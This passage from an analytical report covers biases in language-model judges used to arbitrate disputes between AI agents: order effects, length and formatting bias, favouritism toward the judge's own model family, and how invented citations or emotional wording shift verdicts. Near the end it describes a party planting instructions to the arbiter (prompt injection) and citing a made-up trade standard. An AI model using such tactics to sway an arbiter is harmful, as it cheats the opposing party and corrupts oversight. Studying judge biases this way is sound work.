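Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models on 100 pairs from JudgeBench. Swapping the order within each pair changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model. Repeating the pairs in the same order changed none, so the reversals can't have been random variation between runs.

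A model's internal activity before it answers partly predicts whether swapping the texts would reverse its verdict. Shaik and colleagues recorded this activity just before the verdict and trained a simple classifier on it. Given one pair of texts whose verdict reversed and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier rated the first as more likely to reverse between 62% and 85% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It did better than a prediction based on the model's stated confidence, the lengths of the texts and the verdict itself. These results don't show that the activity causes the reversal.

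In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the internal activity of 41 open judges while the models were running, and found pathways that carry position bias and length bias. Switching off those pathways weakened the biases, which is some causal evidence that they are located in particular parts of the network. It doesn't explain why training puts them there. Such editing requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

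### The same model on another task

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a bias of only 0.041 in the table above. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger bias when they asked it to compare summaries of news articles. They sampled 1,000 pairs and ran each in both orders at temperature zero. Haiku's answer depended on the order in 908 pairs. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and in just one it chose whichever came first. That corresponds to a position bias of about 0.4, ten times the figure from Norman and colleagues.

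The difficulty of the pairs can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Flash was sensitive to order in only 142 pairs of the same summaries. The task clearly matters, and the wording of the prompt may too. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran 21 judges in both orders on three benchmarks of human preferences and listed Haiku 4.5 among five order-sensitive judges. One of those benchmarks was MT-Bench, where Norman and colleagues had found only a modest bias. Operators therefore have to measure a model's position bias on their own kind of dispute, with the prompt they will use, rather than look it up in a published table.

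To separate a judge's preference for a text's content from its bias towards the first position, the operator needs to run the judge in both orders. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, the judge has a preference θ for the content of text A and a bias β towards whichever text comes first. The log-odds that it chooses A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are 2(θ + β) when A comes first and 2(θ − β) when A comes second. Adding the two and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. If the operator only runs the order with A first, it can calculate θ + β but not θ or β separately.

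### Claimant and respondent

Benchmark researchers can shuffle their texts, but in a legal dispute the claimant files first and the respondent answers. A service that pastes the documents into a prompt as they arrive will always put the claimant first. If claimants then win 60% of cases, the operator can't tell whether they bring strong claims or benefit from being first.

If an arbiter has a position bias, a fixed order also makes it favour one class of parties. When money is held in escrow, the buyer will usually be the one who complains, because the seller has delivered and is waiting to be paid. If the complaint always comes first, an arbiter that favours the second text would favour sellers in general. With a position bias of 0.05, a party's chance of winning, averaged over many cases, would be 45% in the unfavourable position and 55% in the favourable one. In disputes over 400 dollars,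 that difference is worth an average of 40 dollars a case.

Suppose the arbiter in the address list dispute finds the two readings of "valid" about equally convincing and, as Haiku did with the summaries, leans towards the second text.

| Order in the prompt | Submission preferred | Verdict | Who gets the 400 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, then seller | Seller's | Release | Seller |
| Seller, then buyer | Buyer's | Refund | Buyer |

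The model could give reasonable arguments for both verdicts. For the first, it might point out that the contract didn't require a test message, and for the second, that a buyer of customer addresses obviously wants to reach customers. It wouldn't mention the order of the submissions in either case, so a party that saw only one award would have no way to spot the problem.

None of these experiments swapped the submissions in an actual dispute. Clear contract terms might reduce the effect of position, because the arbiter could judge by those terms rather than by a general impression of quality. But the address list is in dispute because the contract is unclear, and position is most likely to matter when the arguments are evenly matched.

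### What swapping the order costs

The usual remedy is to run each case in both orders and accept a verdict only if it is the same each time. Otherwise, the researcher records a tie. This removes the advantage of position and needs only one extra call to the model, which costs very little compared with the amount at stake in a 400-dollar dispute.

A tie leaves an arbiter's case undecided and the money in escrow, whereas a benchmark can give each answer half a point. Splitting the 400 dollars equally would give the seller 200, which neither party's reading of the contract supports, and would encourage buyers to bring weak claims in the hope of a tie. Ruling against the buyer, who has the burden of proof as the claimant, would release the money to the seller. In this example, the biased arbiter gave that same verdict when the buyer's submission came first, so the second run would have changed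 nothing. A service could also report the case as undecided and pass it to a human.

Such ties can be common. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested order-swapping with five judges. Position bias was at most 0.04 when the two answers were identical, but this is an easy test because the judge can simply call a tie. On 400 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, swapping left Claude Sonnet 4 with ties in 32.8% of cases. A prompt that made it score five criteria and reason step by step reduced this to 12.5% and raised its agreement with human raters from 58.8% to 69.5%. Much of the sensitivity to order may therefore come from hasty judging.

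Swapping can also lower measured accuracy. When Soumik tested it on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs a better answer with a worse one that is superficially appealing, all five judges lost between 1.5 and 11.1 percentage points. Much of this loss comes from the scoring. A judge that reverses on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single run has an even chance of being correct. Swapping turns that reversal into a tie, which always counts as an error. An arbitration service would make a similar error, with real consequences, if it split the money in cases that one party clearly deserved to win.

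Averaging the verdicts from both orders is an alternative that still names a winner. Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the strength of the verdict for each text across the two orders and chose the text with the higher average. Across eight benchmarks and 50 open judges, mean agreement with human labels rose from 57.7% to 62.5%. The method requires the model's probabilities for each verdict, which most of the providers used by Norman and colleagues don't disclose. When the verdict changes with the order, averaging also decides the case by whatever small difference remains between the two runs, and a party might reasonably object to losing 400 dollars on that basis.

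A verdict that stays the same when the submissions are swapped can still be wrong. For the four small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested, the original verdict was correct on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change it, compared with 47–51% of the pairs where it did.

### Longer submissions

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour the longer text when its content is no better. Researchers were reporting it by 2023, and according to Norman and colleagues, the literature of that period attributed 20–40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. By 2024, researchers had introduced length-controlled win rates, which use a statistical model to remove the effect of answer length from a model's score.

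Verbosity bias later seemed to disappear. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which means that length accounted for at most about one ten-thousandth of the variation in verdicts. They warn that they used only one prompt and one measure of length, and they don't claim that verbosity bias is gone.

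Mukherjee and Sitaram found that length alone predicts the human preference on MT-Bench about 62% of the time. Even a judge that agreed with the experts for entirely good reasons should therefore show some correlation between length and verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost none in 21 judges, which is odd and may partly reflect how they calculated the correlation.

Even a correct correlation between length and verdict would not show whether padding a submission sways the arbitrator. In a benchmark, a longer answer may contain more useful detail or more waffle, and their effects can cancel out on average. To isolate the effect of padding, researchers have to lengthen a text without adding facts and see whether the verdict changes.

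Soumik had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The judges then compared each padded answer with its original and could call a tie, which was the correct response. Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the padded version minus the share in which it chose the original.

| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the padded version (Soumik) |
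|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The correlations are practically identical, but the judges respond differently to padding. Out of 50 pairs, Llama chose the padded version 22 more times than the original. Claude chose the original six more times than the padded version, which could be chance. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. So the judges that resist padding don't simply prefer short texts, and a party that leaves out relevant evidence to seem concise would probably weaken its case.

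This experiment is small, and some of the added explanation may have made the answers clearer, so a preference for them may not be pure bias. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three human raters compared each of 250 padded answers with its original to check whether the padding had changed the quality.

Padding a submission can also hurt its chances. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones on school mathematics problems. Reward models score answers during the training of other models and, unlike an arbiter, don't write out a verdict. Making solutions two to three times longer without changing the answer had opposite effects on different models. One older model, DeBERTa, was right 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was short and 83.7% when it was long. The other four did worse when the correct solution was long,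 and the accuracy of one fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

A party therefore can't assume that a longer submission will help, but it can find out by testing drafts on the arbiter's underlying model. If that model were Llama 3.3, the seller's agent might follow its figure of 1,920 with a long account of how it checked each domain, even though the account wouldn't support the seller's definition of "valid". If the model were Claude Sonnet 4, the agent would do better to stop after the figure. The respondent has a small extra advantage because it can read the claim before deciding how long its answer should be.

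Formatting may matter more than length. Soumik also gave the judges the same content both as plain prose and with headings, lists and other formatting. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 for Llama to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4, which had not favored padding, scored +0.68. On a sample of the same pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

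Correcting for order does not remove the preference for longer answers and can give it more influence. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested agreed with human labels 48.3% of the time on a single run, but only 45.6% after averaging both orders. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. Position bias had happened to turn some verdicts away from the longer, worse answer, and averaging removed that bias, so the preference for length affected the verdicts more.

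## Does an arbiter favour a party from its own model family?

An arbiter may also be influenced by which model wrote a submission, regardless of the submission's position, length or formatting. In the address list dispute, the buyer's agent might run on Claude and the seller's on a GPT model, with Claude as the arbiter, as it is at Arbitova. If Claude gives extra weight to text that resembles its own, the buyer has an advantage unrelated to the dispute over what "valid" means.

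Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output more than the quality justifies. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made the effect widely known in 2024 by showing that language models can recognise their own news summaries and tend to favour them. Family preference is the same tendency towards a different model from the same family, for example when a large Qwen model favours text from a small one. A judge may also favour any model that behaves similarly to it, even one from a rival developer.

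Self-preference can affect a dispute only when a party runs on the same model as the arbiter. Preference for the arbiter's model family could affect many more disputes, because each large developer offers several models.

### Better text or a biased judge?

A judge that usually picks its own family's text may be biased, or that text may be better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 clinical questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%.

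Most of the difference probably comes from the quality of the answers, although these figures alone make Opus look extremely biased towards itself and Qwen look biased against itself. The eight judges together put Opus first in 69.3% of rankings and gave Qwen 3.8 27B the worst average rank. An arbitration service would also have trouble telling bias from ability in its own records. If parties that run on Claude won 60% of their cases before a Claude arbiter, the arbiter might be partial, or Claude might be better at gathering evidence.

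### Comparing judges on the same text

Awuni and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to solve this problem. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) answered the same 194 prompts, giving six pairs of families per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. By their account, no judge graded its own output, so any preference they found is for the family.

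A text earns 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. Let P(*j*,*c*) be the average support that the judge from family *j* gives to texts from family *c*. Each judge hands out six points per prompt, one for each pair, and each family takes part in three pairs. A judge's four averages therefore always add up to 2, and their mean is one half. Awuni and colleagues split this support into four parts:

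P(*j*,*c*) = μ + *a*ⱼ + *b*_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall mean of 0.5, and *a*ⱼ is the judge's general generosity, which is zero because every judge has the same mean. *b*_c is the strength of family *c* across all judges, and γ_jc is the extra support judge *j* gives family *c* beyond what the other terms account for. By definition, the *b* terms sum to zero over the four candidates, and the γ terms sum to zero over the candidates for each judge and over the judges for each candidate. Family preference is γ_ff, the extra support family *f* gets from its own judge.

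The obvious test is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the other three. Since the *b* and γ terms of those three must add up to −*b*_f and −γ_ff, the difference is

(*b*_f + γ_ff) + (*b*_f + γ_ff)/3 = (4/3)(*b*_f + γ_ff)

The result still depends on the quality of the family's texts, *b*_f, so a judge will look biased if its family writes good texts, and a real bias can go undetected if the texts are poor.

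The alternative is to keep the candidate fixed and compare judges, asking whether family *f* gets more support from its own judge than from the other three. Those three all see the same quality *b*_f, and their γ terms add up to −γ_ff, so the difference is

(*b*_f + γ_ff) − (*b*_f − γ_ff/3) = (4/3)γ_ff

Quality no longer affects the comparison. The two tests give quite different results on the same data. The last column of the table can be calculated from the published support figures, because each judge's averages add up to 2.

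| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift (same text, different judges) | Own family minus others (same judge, different texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same lift, but Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Comparing how a single judge rates different families' texts therefore makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi perfectly fair. Across the four families, the bias measured this way has a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. The corrected lift averages 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4) and ranges from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

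The correction removes the effect of a family's average quality, but a judge might still be better than other judges at spotting which particular answers from its own family are good. Awuni and colleagues tested this using pairs on which two human annotators, who didn't know the source of the texts, had agreed. They could match 248 of these pairs to judgments from all four judges. On those pairs, sharing a family with the judge multiplied a text's odds of winning by about 1.45 (a coefficient of 0.370 on the log-odds scale). The coefficient rose slightly, to 0.382, when the analysis included the human verdict, whereas it should have shrunk if the judges had only been rewarding better answers. However, the annotators often disagreed, so both may have missed smaller differences in quality.

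The effect's direction is more consistent than its size. Awuni and colleagues ran 72 versions of the analysis, varying the prompts, judge sizes and treatment of ties, and the lift was positive in all of them, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing Qwen from the judges reduced the lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points. In a second run with smaller judges at full numerical precision, the average lift was 6.6 points, but the individual lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer statistically significant.

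Judges raised the win rates of models from their own family by similar amounts on a different task. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large judge models compared feedback written by small models. The Gemma judge gave the small Gemma model a win rate 3.8% higher than the other judges did, and the Llama judge gave the small Llama model a win rate 2.6% higher.

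### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. Text is familiar to a judge if the judge assigns high probabilities to its tokens. Awuni and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest. This means the judge gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in its own family's answers and about 25% in the others.

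Familiarity accounts for much of the statistical association between model family and verdict. With controls for quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient was 0.299. Adding a control for familiarity reduced it by 61%, to 0.116, which was still statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. In regressions of this kind, adding a variable can change a coefficient even if that variable explains nothing. Shared training might also make a judge both better at predicting its family's text and more likely to prefer it, without one causing the other. As Awuni and colleagues point out, a proper test would vary the text's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

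If familiarity does matter, a judge should also favour familiar text from other developers' models. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how similarly two models behaved, adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this relationship remained after they controlled for accuracy, even for the best judges, and similarity mattered more for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

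Overall similarity between texts seems to matter less. When Awuni and colleagues added a standard measure of similarity in meaning and style to their analysis, it had no predictive value.

### Why other studies disagree

Not every model favours its own answers when judging. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders.

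The measure is the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline taken from pairs of other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score, +0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%.

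These figures compare different texts under the same judge, and that kind of comparison was misleading for Qwen and Yi. Yang and colleagues rely on the two outside scorers to remove differences in quality, but the scorers agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.658). If Claude's answers had some weakness that both scorers missed, an impartial judge would also have preferred the other answers. To rule that out, the measure would need to include how other judges decided the same pairs.

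The baseline also indicates that some of the nine models rarely made a stable choice. It measures how often a judge picks one designated answer in both orders, so a judge whose choice never changed with the order would score about 0.5. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.08 and 0.11, which means they chose the same answer in both orders for only around a fifth of pairs, or fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for about 84% of pairs, so position bias can't explain its result.

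For each answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank it got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven judges. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Moving up one place in a list of eight means beating one more of seven rivals, so this equals an increase of about 17 percentage points in the head-to-head win rate. When the same models judged consultations with simulated patients, the advantage was 0.53 to 0.62 places, or roughly 8 to 9 percentage points.

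Their results also show how much depends on the measure, because each judge scored the answers on a rubric as well as ranking them.

| Judge | Places by which it ranked its own answer higher than other judges did | Its score for its own answer minus other judges' scores (0–5 scale) | Share of competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
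| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers much lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher than they did. Terra is probably a strict marker that gave other models' answers even lower scores. Strictness doesn't affect ranks, so Ansari and colleagues treat them as the main result.

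Strictness probably explains some of the mixed findings elsewhere too. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score one another's answers to 420 questions. Most models scored their own answers higher than the other models did, but several scored them about the same or lower. Margalit and colleagues note that their figures don't separate self-preference from how generous a judge is in general. *UDA* (2025) found that judges on the Arena-Hard benchmark rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

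One well-designed study, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), found no evidence that judges favour models from their own family when scoring health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. It compared different judges' scores for the same answers and also subtracted the human ratings. Judges' scores for models from their own family differed from other judges' scores by at most 0.035 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

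This result covers only two families, because only two of the three models that wrote answers also served as judges. The judges' scores were also poor in general, with an average correlation of about 0.09 with human scores, and the typical judge used less than half the human range. A judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones may be unable to show much preference for one writer. The judges also scored each answer separately and didn't have to choose between them.

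These studies suggest that the preference is common but not universal, and that it is clearer when a judge ranks texts than when it scores them one at a time. An arbiter has to decide between two parties, so the ranking results are probably the better guide. The preference also varies with the task, and was smaller in the patient consultations. A service would have to measure its own arbiter's preference by giving the same submissions to arbiters from other families.

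### The model or the family?

Ansari and colleagues included two models from each developer, and judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, and that it can't show whether the other model in the family shares the preference.

The two published averages can be combined to give a rough estimate, however. Let *e* be the number of places by which a model raises its own answer, and *s* the number by which the other model in its family raises that answer, both measured against judges from other families. Averaging over the family's two judges gives

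(*e* + *s*)/2 = 1.27

The figure of 1.22 compares each model with seven other judges, one of which belongs to its own family and shares some of the preference. Therefore

*e* − *s*/7 = 1.22

The solution is *s* ≈ 1.16 and *e* ≈ 1.39. If the second model had no preference for its relative's answers, the family average would have been about 0.6 places rather than 1.27. So on these questions a party would gain nearly as much from an arbiter of its own family as from one using its exact model. The calculation assumes that both figures are plain averages over all models and questions, and it can't show whether the result holds for each developer.

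Evidence from judges that compare descriptions of images is weaker but points in the same direction. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), four Qwen-based models judged one another's output, and the judge favoured the other model in 9 of the 12 possible combinations, compared with about six expected by chance.

### Hiding the parties' models

Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference didn't fall when the models' names were hidden, as an arbitration service could do for the parties to a dispute. On 200 questions, self-preference was 1.24 places in rankings made with the names hidden and 1.15 places with them visible.

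Margalit and colleagues found that showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others. A service still has reason to hide names, since an arbiter might favour or distrust a well-known one. But it can't expect hiding them to remove self-preference, because the arbiter still sees the style of the text.

Changing the text might work better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, looked at response style and at the data used in the later stages of training as two ways to reduce self-preference. An arbitration service could have a model from a third family rewrite both submissions in the same plain style, which would make it harder for the arbiter to recognise its own family's writing. But the rewriting model might drop a qualification or improve a weak argument, so the parties would need a chance to correct the rewritten submissions, as they have with the American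 Arbitration Association's summaries.

Having the judge compare texts one criterion at a time may also remove some of the bias. Yang and colleagues had the more biased models choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then pick the one that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

### Evidence from debates and complaints

Debates between models resemble arbitration more than ordinary grading does, because each side argues for a position and tries to win. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023), two models debated how to translate difficult Chinese sentences. GPT-4 judged 400 debates between itself and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with each model taking the affirmative side in half of them, and it could declare a tie.

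| Affirmative side | Negative side | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 120 | 77 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |

As judge, GPT-4 chose the side that ran on GPT-4 in 256 of the 400 debates between different models, or 64%. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is not impartial. But GPT-4 was also the better translator when human raters scored the two models without a debate, and no second judge decided the same debates. The result has the same weakness as the comparison of texts under a single judge. OpenAI developed both debaters, so the experiment tests whether a judge prefers its own model to another model from the same family, not whether it prefers its own family.

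In the third row of the table, GPT-4 fills every role, so preference for a model can't affect the outcome, yet the negative side won nearly twice as often as the affirmative side. Liang and colleagues suggest that the affirmative side, which speaks first, tends to make mistakes that the other side corrects. A claimant and a respondent also have different roles, and using the same model for both would not make those roles equal.

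By contrast, the later paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own base model more highly. The models debated questions about stories that only the debaters could read. One possible reason for the result is that debaters had to support their claims with quotations, which would leave less room for style to influence the judges. An arbiter that weighs quoted terms and logs might likewise be less prone to favouritism.

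Complaints about poor service are closer still to the disputes that agents will bring. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 as the main judge of how well seven models, including GPT-5 itself, handled a benchmark of 2,500 complaints to airlines, hotels, shops and other businesses. GPT-5 gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly higher scores overall than it gave itself. Any preference for its own work was too weak to put that work first, but DeepSeek's lead might have been larger under a neutral judge. GPT-5 was also rating how agents treated customers, not deciding who was owed money.

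### Four arrangements of arbiter and parties

Whether a preference affects a verdict depends on the other party as well. If an arbiter favours both parties equally, the two advantages cancel.

| The arbiter shares a family with | Effect of the preference | What can still tilt the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither party | No family preference | Closer resemblance to one party's model |
| One party | Favours that party | Everything else that affects a verdict |
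| Both parties | Cancels if the arbiter favours both equally | The arbiter's own reading of the contract, and the order of the submissions |
| One party, as exactly the same model | Favours that party, probably most strongly | A smaller advantage if the other party is from the same family |

An arbiter from a third family is the safest choice in the address list dispute, but it isn't necessarily neutral. If Goel and colleagues are right, a Gemini arbiter might favour whichever of Claude and GPT behaves more like Gemini. Mukherjee and colleagues compared how judges scored the same answers and found that each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers. The developers' names are therefore only a partial guide, and a service should also check how similar the models are.

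When only one party shares the arbiter's model family, nothing offsets the arbiter's preference for that party. The largest advantage should go to a party that runs on exactly the arbiter's model and faces an opponent from another family. If the opponent instead runs on another model in the arbiter's family, that advantage would fall from 1.39 places to about 0.2 (1.39 − 1.16), based on the estimates from the medical questions.

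If both parties run on the arbiter's model, its preference for its own text can't decide the case, and Liang and colleagues recommend either this arrangement or three different models. But the arbiter may still favour one answer to the underlying question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reports that models judging debates on questions where people disagree, such as moral dilemmas, kept to their initial positions whichever models were debating. If Claude interprets a "valid" address as one that accepts mail, the seller may lose before any arbiter that runs on Claude, even if the seller's agent does too. Both agents might also overlook the arbiter's mistakes, because models from one family can make the same ones.

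How often an arbiter shares a model family with one party, both or neither depends on the share of agents that use that family. If that share is *m* and parties meet at random, exactly one party belongs to the family in a fraction 2*m*(1 − *m*) of disputes. When *m* is 40%, that is 48% of disputes, while both parties belong to it in 16% and neither does in 36%. A service that always uses an arbiter from a popular family will therefore often give one party an advantage. To assign an arbiter from a third family, the service needs to know which models the parties run on, but it doesn't have to tell the arbiter.

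### What the preference could cost

Suppose the 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues measured carried over to 1,000 evenly balanced disputes worth 400 dollars each, with one party in each dispute from a given model family. Replacing arbiters from other families with one from that party's family would move about 67 verdicts, worth 26,800 dollars in total, to that side. This could happen without the arbiter intending it or having any agreement with the party.

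This comparison slightly overstates the advantage over a neutral arbiter, because in a third of the relevant pairs the other judges in the experiment were comparing the text with one from their own family. On average, judges gave their own families about 55% of the available support, rather than an even 50%. About 50 of the 1,000 verdicts would differ from a neutral arbiter's, shifting 20,000 dollars in total, or an average of 20 dollars a case. If only 48% of disputes had exactly one party from the arbiter's family, as in the example above, about 24 verdicts per 1,000 would differ.

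The true figure could be higher. The four families in the experiment are old by the standards of late 2026, and their judges often chose based on the order of the texts, which left less opportunity for other preferences to affect the verdict. On the pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating this as a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear much more often than others. The newer models in the medical study had an average lift of about 17 points, but that figure is for their own answers. Doctors have not yet finished checking whether those answers deserved it.

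There are also good reasons to expect a smaller effect in arbitration. The prompts in the experiment were mostly open-ended, so a judge had little to go on apart from the answers, whereas an arbiter also has the contract and the logs. Many disputes will not be evenly balanced, and a small preference would rarely change the outcome when one side has a much stronger case. Awuni and colleagues didn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT, or questions whose answers a judge could verify.

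The parties might also remove the difference themselves. If arbiters favour familiar text, the seller's agent could pay a few cents to have the arbiter's own model write its submission. If the buyer's agent did the same, the preference would cancel, much as it does when both parties run on that model.

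## Can a party win with rhetoric, false authority or planted instructions?

A party can rarely choose the arbiter's model, but it can always try to influence the ruling through what it writes. In the address list dispute, the seller's agent could do this in three ways. It could argue its case better, for instance by finding a message in which the buyer's agent accepted a lower price for untested addresses. It could add cues that aren't evidence, such as a confident tone, a claim of expertise or a citation to a trade standard that doesn't exist. Or it could plant an instruction to the arbiter in its submission or in the list itself (prompt injection).

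A good arbiter gives weight to the better argument, ignores the empty cues and doesn't obey the planted instruction. To tell an argument from an empty cue, it has to ask how likely a party would be to make the same statement if it were in the wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | seller is right) / P(statement | seller is wrong)

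Suppose the arbiter starts at even odds. A delivery log signed by an independent mail service might be four times as likely to exist if the seller is right as if the seller is wrong. This likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the seller's chance from 50% to 80%. But the seller's agent can claim that an expert approved the list even if none did. If it would make this claim whether the seller is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the odds shouldn't change. If parties with bad cases make such claims more often than parties with good ones, the ratio is below 1, and the arbiter should count the claim against the party that made it.

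### Invented citations and angry wording

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Shreyas Subramanian, Scale AI, November 2026) measured how far such cues move current judges. Three models wrote their verdicts as text: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 (which reasoned first) and GPT-5.6 (run once with reasoning and once without). Each compared pairs of answers from CALM, a published collection of bias tests, and then saw the same pairs with one answer altered. Some changes added a book reference or a web address to the worse answer. Others replaced the better answer with an angry, fearful or sad version, or the worse answer with a cheerful one.

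| Share of verdicts that changed | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer cites a book | 31% | 33% | 29% | 31% |
| Worse answer cites a web address | 28% | 32% | 30% | 27% |
| Better answer sounds angry | 69% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Better answer sounds fearful | 82% | 82% | 78% | 71% |
| Better answer sounds sad | 79% | 79% | 69% | 58% |
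| Worse answer sounds cheerful | 9% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The fake references changed about 30% of verdicts, and reasoning made little difference. Most of these changes were from right to wrong. Opus was right on 89% of the original pairs, so at most 11% of its verdicts could change from wrong to right. The book reference changed 31%, so at least 20% of all verdicts went from right to wrong. Random variation can't explain this, because lengthening the worse answer changed only 3% of Opus's verdicts.

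Subramanian had told the judges not to reward a confident tone, but the instructions didn't mention citations, and the judges couldn't look up anything beyond the text they were given. An arbiter may be in the same position. The seller's agent might cite a trade standard that defines a valid address as one with the correct form and a working mail server. If that standard exists, it would settle the dispute. But if the American Arbitration Association's restriction to the parties' submissions stops the arbiter from looking up a reference, only the other party can expose an invented one.

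The seller's agent might invent a standard by mistake and cite it in good faith, much as the Quebec arbitrator's tool invented legal authorities. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, courts increasingly receive filings with citations that AI tools have made up.

Emotional wording had a larger effect than citations, but it hurt the side that used it. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Opus compare every rewritten answer with its original to check that the content hadn't changed. The results were nearly the same when the analysis included only rewrites that both models approved.

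It is less clear that an angry party would lose a dispute this way. The judges were told to value helpfulness, and an assistant that answers a user's question angrily has arguably given a worse answer, but a buyer who complains angrily about a bad delivery has the same claim as a calm one. Agents can also write in a neutral tone, so the risk is probably greatest when an agent pastes in messages from the person it represents.

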